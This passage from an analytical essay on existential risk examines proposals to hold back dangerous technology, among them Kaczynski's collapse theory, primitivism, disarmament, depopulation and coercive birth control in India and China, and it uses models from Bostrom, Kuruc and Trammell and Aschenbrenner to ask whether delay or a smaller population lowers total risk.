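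The economist Robin Hanson (2018) thinks this theory is poorly argued. In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, he replies that most large competitors do spend heavily to prepare for rare disasters. The economies of different countries have risen and fallen together for centuries, yet the world economy has never shrunk by half. A total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, which would leave about a billionth of it. Hanson adds that the theory should be easy to test on small systems of competitors, but he knows of no test that supports it. The economic record he cites is only partly reassuring, because past recessions are a poor guide to the effects of an engineered pandemic.

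Hanson says that even if Kaczynski were right, dividing the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions would be better than destroying civilization. Turchin lists a similar idea, a retreat from globalization, under controlled regression, and warns that it might make wars more likely.

### The primitivist case

Zerzan, an American anarchist, would go back much further than Kaczynski, who was willing to keep water wheels and blacksmiths. Zerzan's movement, anarcho-primitivism, objects to farming. According to Gizmodo, its followers believe the move from hunting and gathering to agriculture was a terrible mistake that led to social classes, coercion and unchecked population growth.

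In *Why Primitivism?*, Zerzan (2002) points to species extinctions, ocean dead zones, global warming and poisoned soil as signs of a general crisis. In *Future Primitive*, he blames the division of labour for much of it. He describes life before farming as one of "leisure, intimacy with nature, sensual wisdom, sexual equality and health" (quoted in the Civic Media Center's library catalogue entry for *Future Primitive*).

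He is not mainly concerned with existential risk, but his proposal would greatly reduce some of it, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus without thousands of specialists who rely on others to produce their food.

The evidence on how well foragers lived is mixed. Skeletons show that people in many early farming villages were shorter and had worse teeth than the foragers before them. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee found that adults in one Kalahari group spent less than 20 hours a week getting food. When he also counted toolmaking and housework, the total was more than 40 hours. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan reported in 2007 that roughly 40 per cent of children in the hunter-gatherer groups they studied died before the age of 15. Kaczynski himself wrote an essay attacking the idea that primitive life was idyllic.

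### What Wells proposed

In his map, Turchin credits Wells with the idea of using a small catastrophe to prevent a large one. Wells thought a catastrophe could save the species, but he did not have a small one in mind, and he did not suggest causing it.

In *Apocalypse When?*, Popescu (2009) reports a talk in which Wells said that human survival depends on "some cataclysm that wipes out civilization". Wells said this might be doomsday for four billion people, more than half of everyone then alive, but would probably save the species by destroying the technology people could use to destroy themselves. In a later article, *The Case for Survival Colonies*, Wells calls letting civilization collapse one of the surest ways to prevent extinction. Civilization would then rebuild, he writes, "wiser for the experience". But he immediately asks how people could save civilization without endangering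 the species, and invites readers to suggest a plan. He himself recommends founding colonies of at least 100 people that could survive various disasters.

Wells based his forecasts on statistics rather than on a list of dangers. He combined projections of population and technology with data on how long businesses and stage shows last, because they, like civilization, have no fixed lifespan. He put the risk of civilization's collapse at about 9 per cent a decade and thought extinction about a third as likely. He accepted that the figures might be wrong by a factor of two or three. A graduate student who heard the talk told Popescu that nothing in it was "remotely provable". Even if the forecasts are right, data on the lifespans of businesses and stage shows cannot be used to predict whether the survivors of a collapse would be wiser.

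Causing a small catastrophe on purpose would be mass murder, and nobody could be sure of keeping it small.

### How many people could eat

Kaczynski conceded that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world can't feed its population without advanced technology. The number of deaths depends on which earlier level of technology people return to.

| Way of getting food | People it could feed | Share of 8.2 billion people |
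|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | At most 100 million | About 1 per cent |
| Farming as in 1700 | About 600 million | 7 per cent |
| Farming as in 1800 | About 1 billion | 12 per cent |
| Today's farming without synthetic nitrogen fertilizer | About 4.3 billion | 52 per cent |

The figure for hunting and gathering comes from Anarkismo's *Is primitivism realistic?*, where an anarchist critic of Zerzan relies on estimates of how much wild food the planet could supply. The figures for 1700 and 1800 are the world's population in those years.

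Fertilizer matters so much because crops need nitrogen and most can't take it from the air. Factories combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that this process fed 48 per cent of the world's people. The estimate assumes present diets, and farms could feed more people without the process if people ate the grain they now give to animals and farmers planted more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil. But a society without industry would also lose tractors, powered irrigation pumps and lorries, so even four billion survivors is probably too hopeful.

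The loss would include medicine as well as food. A speaker in The MIT Press Reader's *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?* mentions a burst appendix that would have been fatal at 21 without modern medicine.

Kaczynski replied that the system might well break down anyway, and that the bigger it grows, the worse its breakdown will be. On that view, an early collapse would save lives. The argument holds only if a collapse is coming, and even then the death toll would not grow forever, since the United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. He also argued that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life, but he was making that choice for billions of people who could make it for themselves.

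A slow regression would be less cruel. Suppose people had so few children that each generation was half the size of the one before. The population would still take about a century to fall from eight billion to one billion, and the dangerous technology would remain in use for most of that time.

### Whether people would forget

Kaczynski answered the claim that technology never goes backwards by distinguishing small-scale technology, which a village can manage unaided, from technology that depends on a large organization. When Rome fell, smiths went on making steel, but aqueducts fell into disrepair. A few craftsmen today could not make a refrigerator, because they would need factory parts, copper wire, a suitable gas and electricity. He thought that if people lost such technology for a generation, they would need centuries to rebuild it.

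Kaczynski was right that complex industry is fragile, though he exaggerated the Roman case, since Pope Adrian I repaired several of Rome's aqueducts in the eighth century. But survivors of a modern collapse would know things no Roman knew, such as that germs cause disease and that turning a magnet inside a coil of wire makes electricity. They could pass on each of these facts in a sentence. Kaczynski himself feared that people would restart the factories within a few years. Moen points out that to make industry's return impossible, revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer with a copy of Wikipedia, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education.

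People might also forget techniques without anyone forcing them to. The most disputed example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Aboriginal people. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped both by about 3,000 years ago.

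In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to keep its skills. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger group has more of these lucky learners. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, α measures how hard the skill is to copy, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill holds steady when *N* equals e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, about 620 people are enough. If it is nine times β, the group needs about 4,550. An isolated group of 1,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

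Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their surroundings, and that environment predicts the complexity of foragers' tools better than population size does. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that neither archaeology nor studies of living peoples support a general link between population size and complexity. The Tasmanians may also have had good reason to give up fish if seals and shellfish offered more energy for the same effort.

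If Henrich is right, small and scattered bands of survivors could lose much of their technical knowledge. But the loss in Tasmania took thousands of years, among people who had no writing and no contact with anyone else. Hundreds of millions of farmers with books would be less likely to suffer such a loss.

Aboriginal Tasmanians lived with simple tools until British colonists arrived with guns in 1803. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal people, though their descendants live in Tasmania today.

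### Japan and the gun

Kaczynski accepted in a note to the manifesto that European society "always won out" against primitive societies because of its technology. If technology decides such conflicts, any group that rearmed after a collapse could conquer those that did not. His later theory, in which groups that restrain themselves lose to competitors that don't, leads to the same conclusion.

Japan seems to be a counterexample. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Gunners helped win major battles. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in the early 1600s, they put gunmakers under official control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. The American essayist Noel Perrin told this story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as proof that people can choose to go back. He thought the large warrior class disliked a weapon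 that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could do without guns because its islands were hard to invade.

Historians have since challenged much of this account. Conrad Totman objected soon after the book appeared that Japan needed few guns because it was at peace. In 2009 David Howell showed that guns had never disappeared. Farmers used great numbers of them, often under licence, to protect their crops from boar and deer, and lords kept others in their armouries. So Japan kept the gun, but a government that had already defeated its rivals limited a weapon that might have been used against it. For two centuries no foreign power tested this arrangement. In 1853 an American squadron arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. When civil war broke out in 1868, both sides fought with imported rifles.

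The shoguns could limit guns because they governed a single group of islands with good roads and many officials. A worldwide ban on machines would need inspectors everywhere, and without machines they would travel slowly. In 1800 a ship from England took several months to reach Australia. Someone could build a foundry and arm a province before any inspector heard of it. In the text that The Washington Post printed, Kaczynski warned that revolutionaries who tried to enforce social justice would need fast transport and communications, and so would end up keeping most technology. Inspectors enforcing a ban on machines would likewise need aircraft and radios, and therefore factories, and they would be the best-armed people in the world.

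Kaczynski's plan had no enforcement and relied on the difficulty of rebuilding industry. He noted that of four civilizations about equally advanced in the late Middle Ages, only Europe's went on to develop rapidly. He thought that if industry returned after 500 or 1,000 years, the people of that time would have to deal with it.

### Dangers that would end

If people did go back and stayed there, nobody could build advanced AI, which requires chip factories, or make new engineered pathogens, which requires modern laboratories. Nuclear war as governments now prepare for it would also become impossible, since it depends on radar, satellites and rapid communication. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 model based on documented close calls, puts the chance that nuclear war ends a civilization on high alert at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year. If the risk stayed constant, such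 a civilization would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years at the lower risk and 69 years at the higher. The current risk may well be lower, because the close calls suggest that the danger fell after the Cold War.

The danger from nuclear material would also outlast industry. Warheads would become unreliable without maintenance, but plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, and highly enriched uranium, of which governments hold well over a thousand tonnes, lasts far longer. A society that industrialized again could find existing stocks of the material that the first nuclear powers had the most difficulty producing.

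Most laboratory pathogens would die once the freezers failed, but some can persist for decades. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and did not declare the island safe until 1990, after treating the ground with formaldehyde. Ordinary epidemics would become much more dangerous without vaccines and antibiotics. Nobody could deflect an asteroid, though human extinction from natural causes is unlikely in any given year. The annual chance is below about 1 in 870,000 if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right to base the limit on how long the whole genus *Homo* has survived.

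### Whether civilization would recover

Researchers who think recovery is likely point out that disasters do not affect all regions equally. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez argues that some regions would probably escape the worst and that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population. At 1 per cent growth a year, much faster than most farming societies have managed, 300 people would take about 1,500 years to become a billion. There is also some encouraging historical evidence. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans without ending their civilization, and people in several parts of the world invented farming independently.

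The Industrial Revolution is more worrying because it began only once, in a country with plenty of coal near the surface. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilization, has pointed out that people have already burned most of the easily reached coal and oil. A second industrial revolution might have to run on charcoal and water power. That might be possible, since Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and survivors could melt down scrap instead of mining ore. But the forests needed for charcoal would compete with farms for land.

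Regression has a problem whether or not people can rebuild. If they can't, humanity is stuck in permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. If they can, they will eventually reinvent the same dangerous technologies and face risks that humanity has already survived once. Regression then helps only if the new civilization handles those risks better. Wells assumed that it would, but people's record of learning from catastrophe is mixed. The First World War led to the League of Nations, but a larger war began 21 years after the first one ended. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine now have them. The people who learned from these wars also had newspapers, archives and schools, which a collapse might destroy.

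### Giving up one class of weapon

Partial regression avoids most of these problems. An army can retire a missile without causing starvation, and inspectors can use satellites to check that the missile is gone.

In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and inspected each other's bases. But the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, and both countries have since fielded new missiles in that range.

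Countries have gone further in eliminating chemical weapons. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was the last declared by any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may still have undeclared weapons, however. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

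A country can also retire the weapons that make accidents most likely. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, has called for scrapping America's land-based nuclear missiles. Because an enemy knows where the silos are, a president who sees signs of an attack may have only minutes to decide whether to launch the missiles before losing them. Those signs could be false. Submarines are much harder to find, so a president can wait before launching their missiles. Defenders of the silos answer that an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them, which makes an attack less attractive.

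*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* supports a milder step, taking missiles off high alert. If such changes halved an annual risk of 1 per cent, the cumulative chance of disaster would take about 138 years to reach 50 per cent, instead of 69. But governments could put the missiles back on alert in a crisis, when the risk of a mistake is highest.

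## Reducing the number of people

Reducing the population would leave dangerous technology in place. It might still lower the risk of catastrophe in three ways, though each effect is weaker than it first appears. There would be fewer people who could attack everyone else, fewer inventors who could discover something lethal, and fewer consumers competing for land, fuel and a stable climate.

### Killing, coercion and choice

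A population can shrink because somebody kills people, because governments force people to have fewer children, or because people choose to have fewer.

Killing can be ruled out at once. Halving the population this way would itself be the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent, since the deaths would be more than three times Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. Killing on a smaller scale would be murder without even the supposed benefit, because the world's population still grows by about 70 million a year.

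Coerced birth control need not kill anyone, but it takes a very personal decision away from nearly everyone. Voluntary decline forces nothing on anyone, so nobody can set its speed or decide where it stops.

### Who wants fewer people

The best-known advocates of voluntary population decline worry about nature, not dangerous inventions. The American activist Les U. Knight started the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) in 1991 to persuade everyone to stop having children. The purpose, according to its website, is to allow the Earth's biosphere to "return to good health".

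Les Knight proposed that people let humanity die out by choosing to have no more children. He made the case in *These EXIT Times* (1991), the newsletter of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT), because he thought human activity would otherwise wipe out millions of other species. The movement's slogan is "May we live long and die out", and he explained that "may" expresses a wish, not a command. People who were already parents could join if they had no more children. He called killing people impractical and immoral, and disowned anyone who tried to bring about extinction by force. He repeated a joke that the chances of everyone volunteering were "slim and none". He mentioned modern weapons mainly to complain that war often harms other species more than it harms people.

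If everyone did volunteer, humanity would go extinct, which is an existential catastrophe even if it happens peacefully. Knight would disagree, but his plan can't help anyone who is trying to avoid extinction.

Other environmentalists want the human population to shrink but not disappear. Truthdig's *What Lower Fertility Rates Mean for Climate Change*, for example, argues that humanity has already exceeded the Earth's carrying capacity, the number of people the planet can support indefinitely, and that a declining population could cut its use of energy and resources with less hardship.

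Turchin rejects depopulation and gives it only a few words, so the argument for it must draw heavily on work done for other purposes.

### Fewer potential attackers

Bostrom considered halving the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves. He thought this might reduce the risk from "easy nukes" and similar technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. If there are 8,000 potential attackers, cutting their number to 4,000 helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000. It achieves nothing if one attacker is enough, or if the weapon requires one in each of several hundred cities.

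Bostrom does not show a calculation, but one can reconstruct it. He suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a weapon is as likely to require between 1 and 10 attackers as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Let *R* be the present number of potential attackers. A weapon that required more than *R* of them would not be this kind of threat, so the possibilities run from 1 to *R*, a range of log₁₀ *R* orders of magnitude. Halving *R* removes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one order of magnitude:

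share of the risk removed = 0.3 / log₁₀ *R*

Halving the population removes 10 per cent of the risk if *R* is 1,000, where the range covers three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent if *R* is a million, where it covers six. For 8,000 attackers, which is one person in a million today, halving removes just under 8 per cent.

Bostrom's estimate was for changing people's motives while their number stayed about the same. It applies to depopulation only if the residual shrinks in proportion to the population. In that case, a fall from eight billion people to one billion would remove about 23 per cent of the risk. Halving the risk would require a population of about 90 million, roughly 1 per cent of today's.

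The residual might not shrink in proportion to the population. It could shrink faster, because young men commit most violent crime and make up a smaller share of a population with few children. But a government that forced people to have fewer children would make enemies, and Ćirković thinks oppressive governments radicalize part of the residual.

A smaller population may also be easier to devastate. Bostrom suggests that if a technology lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, the number that person could kill might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The table shows how many successful attackers it would take to kill 15 per cent of the population in each case.

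| Each attacker can kill | Attackers needed in a world of 8 billion | Attackers needed in a world of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 600 |
| 10 million | 120 | 60 |
| 100 million | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 |

Halving the population would cut the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000, but in most of these cases it would also halve the number of attackers needed, so they would be as dangerous as before. That conclusion is too pessimistic if people also spread out, because a bomb kills fewer people in a smaller city. Still, the estimate that halving the population would achieve a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent is probably generous.

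Population size matters even less where the danger comes from governments. A country with half as many people can keep all its missiles. Bostrom points out that a first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if relations between rival powers were like those between Finland and Sweden. Relations between rival powers depend on a few governments.

Screening could also reduce the number of dangerous people with access to a new technology, and it would be easier than reducing the population by billions. At first, perhaps only experts in a certain type of laboratory could use a dangerous technique in biology. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants for jobs in those laboratories, which would mean checking thousands of people, could noticeably reduce the risk during the first few years.

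### Fewer inventors

A smaller population would presumably make discoveries more slowly, including any lethal ones. But fewer people would be alive in each year before a lethal discovery, and the economist Kevin Kuruc has shown that under simple assumptions the two effects cancel out.

*Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) starts with an invention that arrives after people have lived a fixed number of person-years (one person living for one year). Suppose a lethal invention takes 200 billion person-years of human effort. Ten billion people will reach it in 20 years and five billion in 40, but in both cases people will live 200 billion person-years first.

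In 1968 the economist Edmund Phelps wrote that he would not want to halve the population throughout history, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc answers that a population half the size would on average have waited twice as long for someone like Mozart, so the same number of people would have lived without his music. Likewise, if someone is going to invent a way to end the world, halving the population would on average double the time before that happens, but the same number of people would live before it.

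Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, derives the result from a standard model of economic growth. Let *A* be the level of technology and *N* the population. The constant θ measures how much each person adds to research on average, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Technology then grows at the rate

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = θ*N* *A*^(−β)

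Multiplying both sides by *A*^β gives *A*^(β−1) d*A*/d*t* = θ*N*. Adding this up over time, from a starting level *A*₀, gives

*A*^β = *A*₀^β + βθ*i*

where *i* is the total number of person-years lived since the start. Neither the date nor the size of the population appears in the last equation. A given level of technology always arrives after the same number of person-years, so population determines only how quickly history moves. If a certain level of technology is fatal, a smaller population reaches it later, but no more life is lived beforehand. The extra years are useful only if people can use them to become safer.

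The model assumes that the share of people who do research stays the same. Kuruc finds that a larger population wouldn't necessarily devote a larger share to research, because a larger market gives inventors more customers but also makes ordinary work more valuable.

Other changes to the model do break the result:

- Researchers may duplicate one another's work. Economists often assume that research output rises with the 0.75 power of the number of researchers. In the example above, five billion people would then reach the lethal invention after about 34 years instead of 40, having lived only 168 billion person-years. If researchers instead gain more from working together than they lose to duplication, the smaller population lives more person-years first.
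- People may forget what earlier generations knew, as Henrich thought the Tasmanians did. A small population then needs more person-years to reach the same technology. When Kuruc combines forgetting with duplication, the direction of the overall effect depends on whether people lose 0.1 or 0.3 per cent of their knowledge each year, and nobody has measured the rate.
- A natural disaster may end humanity on a date that has nothing to do with population. A smaller population then lives fewer person-years before it happens. This matters little in the near future. Kuruc cites a 2023 forecasting exercise in which both specialists and skilled general forecasters put the chance of natural extinction by 2100 at about 0.004 per cent. Their estimates for extinction from all causes were 6 and 1 per cent.

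Kuruc also applies the model to attackers. If every person-year carries the same small chance of producing someone who destroys humanity, the expected number of person-years before this happens is the same whatever the size of the population. Halving the population halves the annual risk, but it also halves the number of person-years lived each year.

A newer difficulty is that AI does a growing share of research. In the model, the amount of research depends on the number of people, but a company can run more AI systems without a larger population. If AI did all the research, a world with half the people would reach the lethal invention on about the same date, after half as many person-years.

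### Less pressure on resources

A smaller population would directly reduce the danger that Bostrom calls "worse global warming", in which many people each do a little damage. But changes in the birth rate alter the size of a population very slowly.

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears attribute the delay to population momentum. Today's children will grow up and become parents, so the total population follows much the same path for decades even if each couple has fewer children.

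Kuruc (2026) notes in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that about 75 per cent of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 have already been born. So if births fell by 10 per cent from now on, the population in 2050 would be only 2.5 per cent smaller, and most of the missing people would have been children, who account for little of a country's emissions.

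Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, simulated a much larger change. They compared the population decline that demographers expect with a world in which fertility in every low-fertility country immediately rises to about two children per woman and stays there. By 2100 the second world has only 17 per cent more people. By 2200 it has billions more, yet it is less than 0.1°C warmer, even though emissions in this scenario continue for another century and warming eventually exceeds 4°C. Population makes little difference because by the time the two worlds diverge, each person emits much less than today. In the worst scenarios the difference in warming reaches about a third of a degree, but the planet then warms by some 6°C even with the smaller population.

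These studies do not test a drastic cut in births, which would have a larger effect. But even that effect would come late, because billions of people alive today will still be alive in 2075. The studies are also less independent than they look. Their authors have all belonged to the same research group at the University of Texas, and the Musk Foundation helped pay for the climate simulations. Its founder, Elon Musk, has often warned about falling birth rates. However, the basic argument about timing is easy to check, because it depends mainly on how long people take to grow up.

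Kuruc uses prices to judge how scarce land, minerals and other resources are. If a shortage of farmland left people close to starvation, they would spend nearly everything on food, and landowners would collect much of the world's income. But the owners of all natural resources have received between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of world income over the past 50 years, and they receive less than 1 per cent of income in the United States today. From the world figures, Kuruc estimates that a population 1 per cent smaller would be about 0.05 per cent richer per person.

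Prices leave out things that nobody owns, such as a stable climate or the survival of a wild species, so these figures will not reassure someone who agrees with Truthdig that humanity has exceeded the planet's limits. Kuruc replies that rules protect such things better than a small population does. Small bands of early hunters probably drove many large mammals to extinction, whereas some very populous countries have cleaned up their air and water by law. He concedes that rules are easier to bear in a smaller population, because when a sea can supply only so many fish each year, fewer people means more fish for each.

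Suppose, though, that crowding does raise the risk of a fatal ecological collapse. With a population of 10 billion and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the expected number of person-years lived before the collapse is 10 billion divided by 0.001, or 10 trillion. With five billion people and a risk of 0.05 per cent, the total is the same. Kuruc concludes that, by this measure, halving the population helps only if it cuts the annual risk by more than half, and little is known about whether it would. Anyone who cares about how long humanity lasts, and not about how many people get to live, would also welcome a smaller reduction in risk.

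### The dangers of being few

Some defences cost the same however many people they protect. Geruso and Spears give the example of deflecting an asteroid. A 0.1 per cent income tax on 10 billion people would raise as much as the entire income of 10 million equally rich people. A small population would also have fewer specialists, and might not have enough molecular biologists to develop a new vaccine quickly.

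A decline might be hard to stop once the population had reached the size its advocates wanted. Geruso and Spears looked at 27 countries with good records in which women born in the same year had averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. In none of them has the average since risen above two. If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2345. Geruso and Spears worry that the population could become so small that an ordinary disaster could wipe it out, though they don't think the decline itself would continue to the last couple.

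Geruso and Spears doubt that groups with large families will eventually reverse the decline, because birth rates are falling in those groups too and many of their children leave the group. Knight made a similar argument in 1991. He wrote that "ideas are not easily inherited," as an answer VHEMT volunteers could give to people who asked whether the children of parents who ignored the movement would take over.

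Over the next century or so, the size of the population will probably neither raise nor lower the risk of extinction by much. A dense population spreads diseases faster and catches more of them from animals, but it is also more likely to include some people who are immune. After a nuclear war, a larger population would probably leave more survivors, but shelters and stored food could protect survivors far more cheaply than adding billions of people could. Asteroids and other natural dangers are unlikely to end humanity in any given century. If an engineered pandemic or a disaster with AI comes within 20 years, nearly everyone capable of causing or preventing it has already been born.

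### Forced birth control in India and China

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in June 1975, and her son Sanjay used it to promote mass sterilization. The historian Matthew Connelly describes the campaign in *Fatal Misconception* (2008). Officials had quotas, and some withheld wages, licences or food rations from people who refused. Police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilized about eight million people in a single year, and an official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths. Indira Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, partly because of public anger over the campaign, and sterilizations fell below a million the following year.

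India's birth rate kept falling without another campaign on that scale, from about five children per woman in the mid-1970s to about two today. Geruso and Spears divided Indian women into 16 groups by education, region and religion, and found that births had fallen in every group.

China's birth rate had already dropped steeply before the government introduced its one-child policy in 1980. During the 1970s officials had pressed people to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children, and by the end of the decade the average was approaching two and a half children per woman. Local officials enforced the new policy with fines, forced abortions and sterilizations. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilized about 20 million people. Many parents wanted a son and aborted girls, so by the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls.

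The Chinese government said that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Geruso and Spears reject that claim, since China was also going through social and economic changes that have lowered birth rates elsewhere. They also say that coercive policies around the world have done terrible harm without changing overall birth rates. This second claim is probably too strong for China, where the campaign of the 1970s also involved a good deal of pressure. The demographer Daniel Goodkind argued in 2017 that Chinese birth restrictions since 1970 had prevented several hundred million births.

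Neither government was trying to prevent a technological catastrophe. China's experience suggests that limiting births is unlikely to slow invention, because the number of inventors can rise for decades while the number of births falls. As Chinese families became smaller, more of their children went to university, and China became one of the world's leading producers of scientific research and AI.

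A worldwide programme would also need a government able to monitor pregnancies in every country. A government with that much power could instead monitor dangerous laboratories, which are far fewer than pregnancies and easier to find.

The effects of coercion may also be hard to undo. The Chinese government has allowed couples two children since 2016 and three since 2021, and it now encourages births, but women have only about one child on average.

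## Does delay lower the total risk?

Most proposals for holding technology back could only delay it, because secrets get out, governments repeal bans, and the survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild. Delay may make an existential catastrophe less likely, but it may also just postpone the catastrophe or leave people exposed to other dangers for longer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the fullest argument that slowing technology down usually raises the total risk. They accept that new technology can make the world more dangerous for a while. But they argue that people have to get through this dangerous period, and moving through it more slowly means more years of danger.

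### Adding up the hazard

To find a civilization's chance of lasting for many years, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard rate over all of them and call the sum cumulative risk. If δ(*t*) is the hazard at time *t*, then

cumulative risk *X* = ∫ δ(*t*) d*t*

chance of survival = e^(−*X*)

At a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the cumulative hazard over 100 years is 0.2. The chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is slightly less than 20 per cent because each year's hazard applies only if civilization has survived until then.

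A civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its hazard falls towards zero fast enough. Suppose the hazard adds up to 0.2 this century and halves each century after that. The total approaches 0.4, so the chance of surviving forever is 67 per cent. Suppose instead that the hazard is 0.2 this century, then a half, a third and a quarter of 0.2 in the next three centuries, and so on. Each century is safer than the one before, but the total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually.

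### Why a slow passage is more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with pure state risk, where the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Some levels are more dangerous than others. At one level, for example, people might be able to engineer viruses but not yet make vaccines quickly. If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

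*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. Dividing by it gives the time people spend at each level of technology, so each level adds its hazard multiplied by that time. Doubling the speed halves the total hazard. Similarly, a driver who has to travel the whole length of a road below a crumbling cliff is safer going quickly, as long as the speed doesn't itself cause an accident. If the hazard is 0.2 per cent a year until technology reaches a safe level, taking 100 years to get there carries an 18 per cent risk, and taking 200 years carries a 33 per cent risk.

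Slowing technology down can lower the risk over the next century while raising the total risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year for 50 years, 1 per cent a year for the next 50, and zero after that, the total risk is 42 per cent, all of it within a century. At half the speed, each stage lasts twice as long, so the risk over the first century falls to 10 per cent but the total rises to 67 per cent. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes therefore have a reason to slow technology down, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged in slides for a conference in January 2025.

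There may be no safe level to reach, in which case the cumulative risk has no limit and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change whether a catastrophe eventually happens. A permanent increase in speed might even make survival possible, by making the cumulative risk finite. So in this model, faster progress never lowers the chance of surviving forever. But it can make the catastrophe come sooner, and Bostrom (2019) points out that even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones are dead.

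### Halting for good, or starting again

If technology stops advancing, the annual hazard rate of catastrophe, δ, stays constant. The probability of surviving *t* years is then e^(−δ*t*), which falls towards zero for any positive δ. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 per cent after about 350 years and 86 per cent after 1,000. A permanent halt therefore makes eventual catastrophe certain, even if continued progress would have given people a chance of lasting safety.

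Returning to an earlier level of technology does not solve the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialization and biological dangers again. If each repetition of the century carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk over ten repetitions would be about 65 per cent.

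How much it matters that catastrophe is eventually certain depends on the size of the hazard. At 1 in 100,000 a year, a halted civilization would have an even chance of lasting 69,000 years. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggests that if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than going through that peak. That seems right for anyone planning for the next few thousand years. The case against a halt is much stronger if the present hazard is substantial, but nobody has measured that hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 per cent a year in their main illustration, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and the 0.2 per cent used here is only an example.

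### Whether wealth brings safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, without such a reason, anyone who speeds it up to reduce risk is relying on "blind hope".

Their reason is that as people get richer, extra income matters less to them, while their lives become more valuable to protect. At first people accept dangerous technologies for the income. Later they give up more and more income for safety, for instance by banning risky methods of production or paying to detect pandemics early. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists have found a similar pattern in pollution.

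The hazard falls fast enough only if two conditions hold. First, extra income must lose its value quickly. Economists measure this rate with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and in this model people can survive forever only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. Second, safety spending must work well enough that a society could lower its hazard by devoting all the gains from progress to safety. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy creates danger too fast and research yields less and less.

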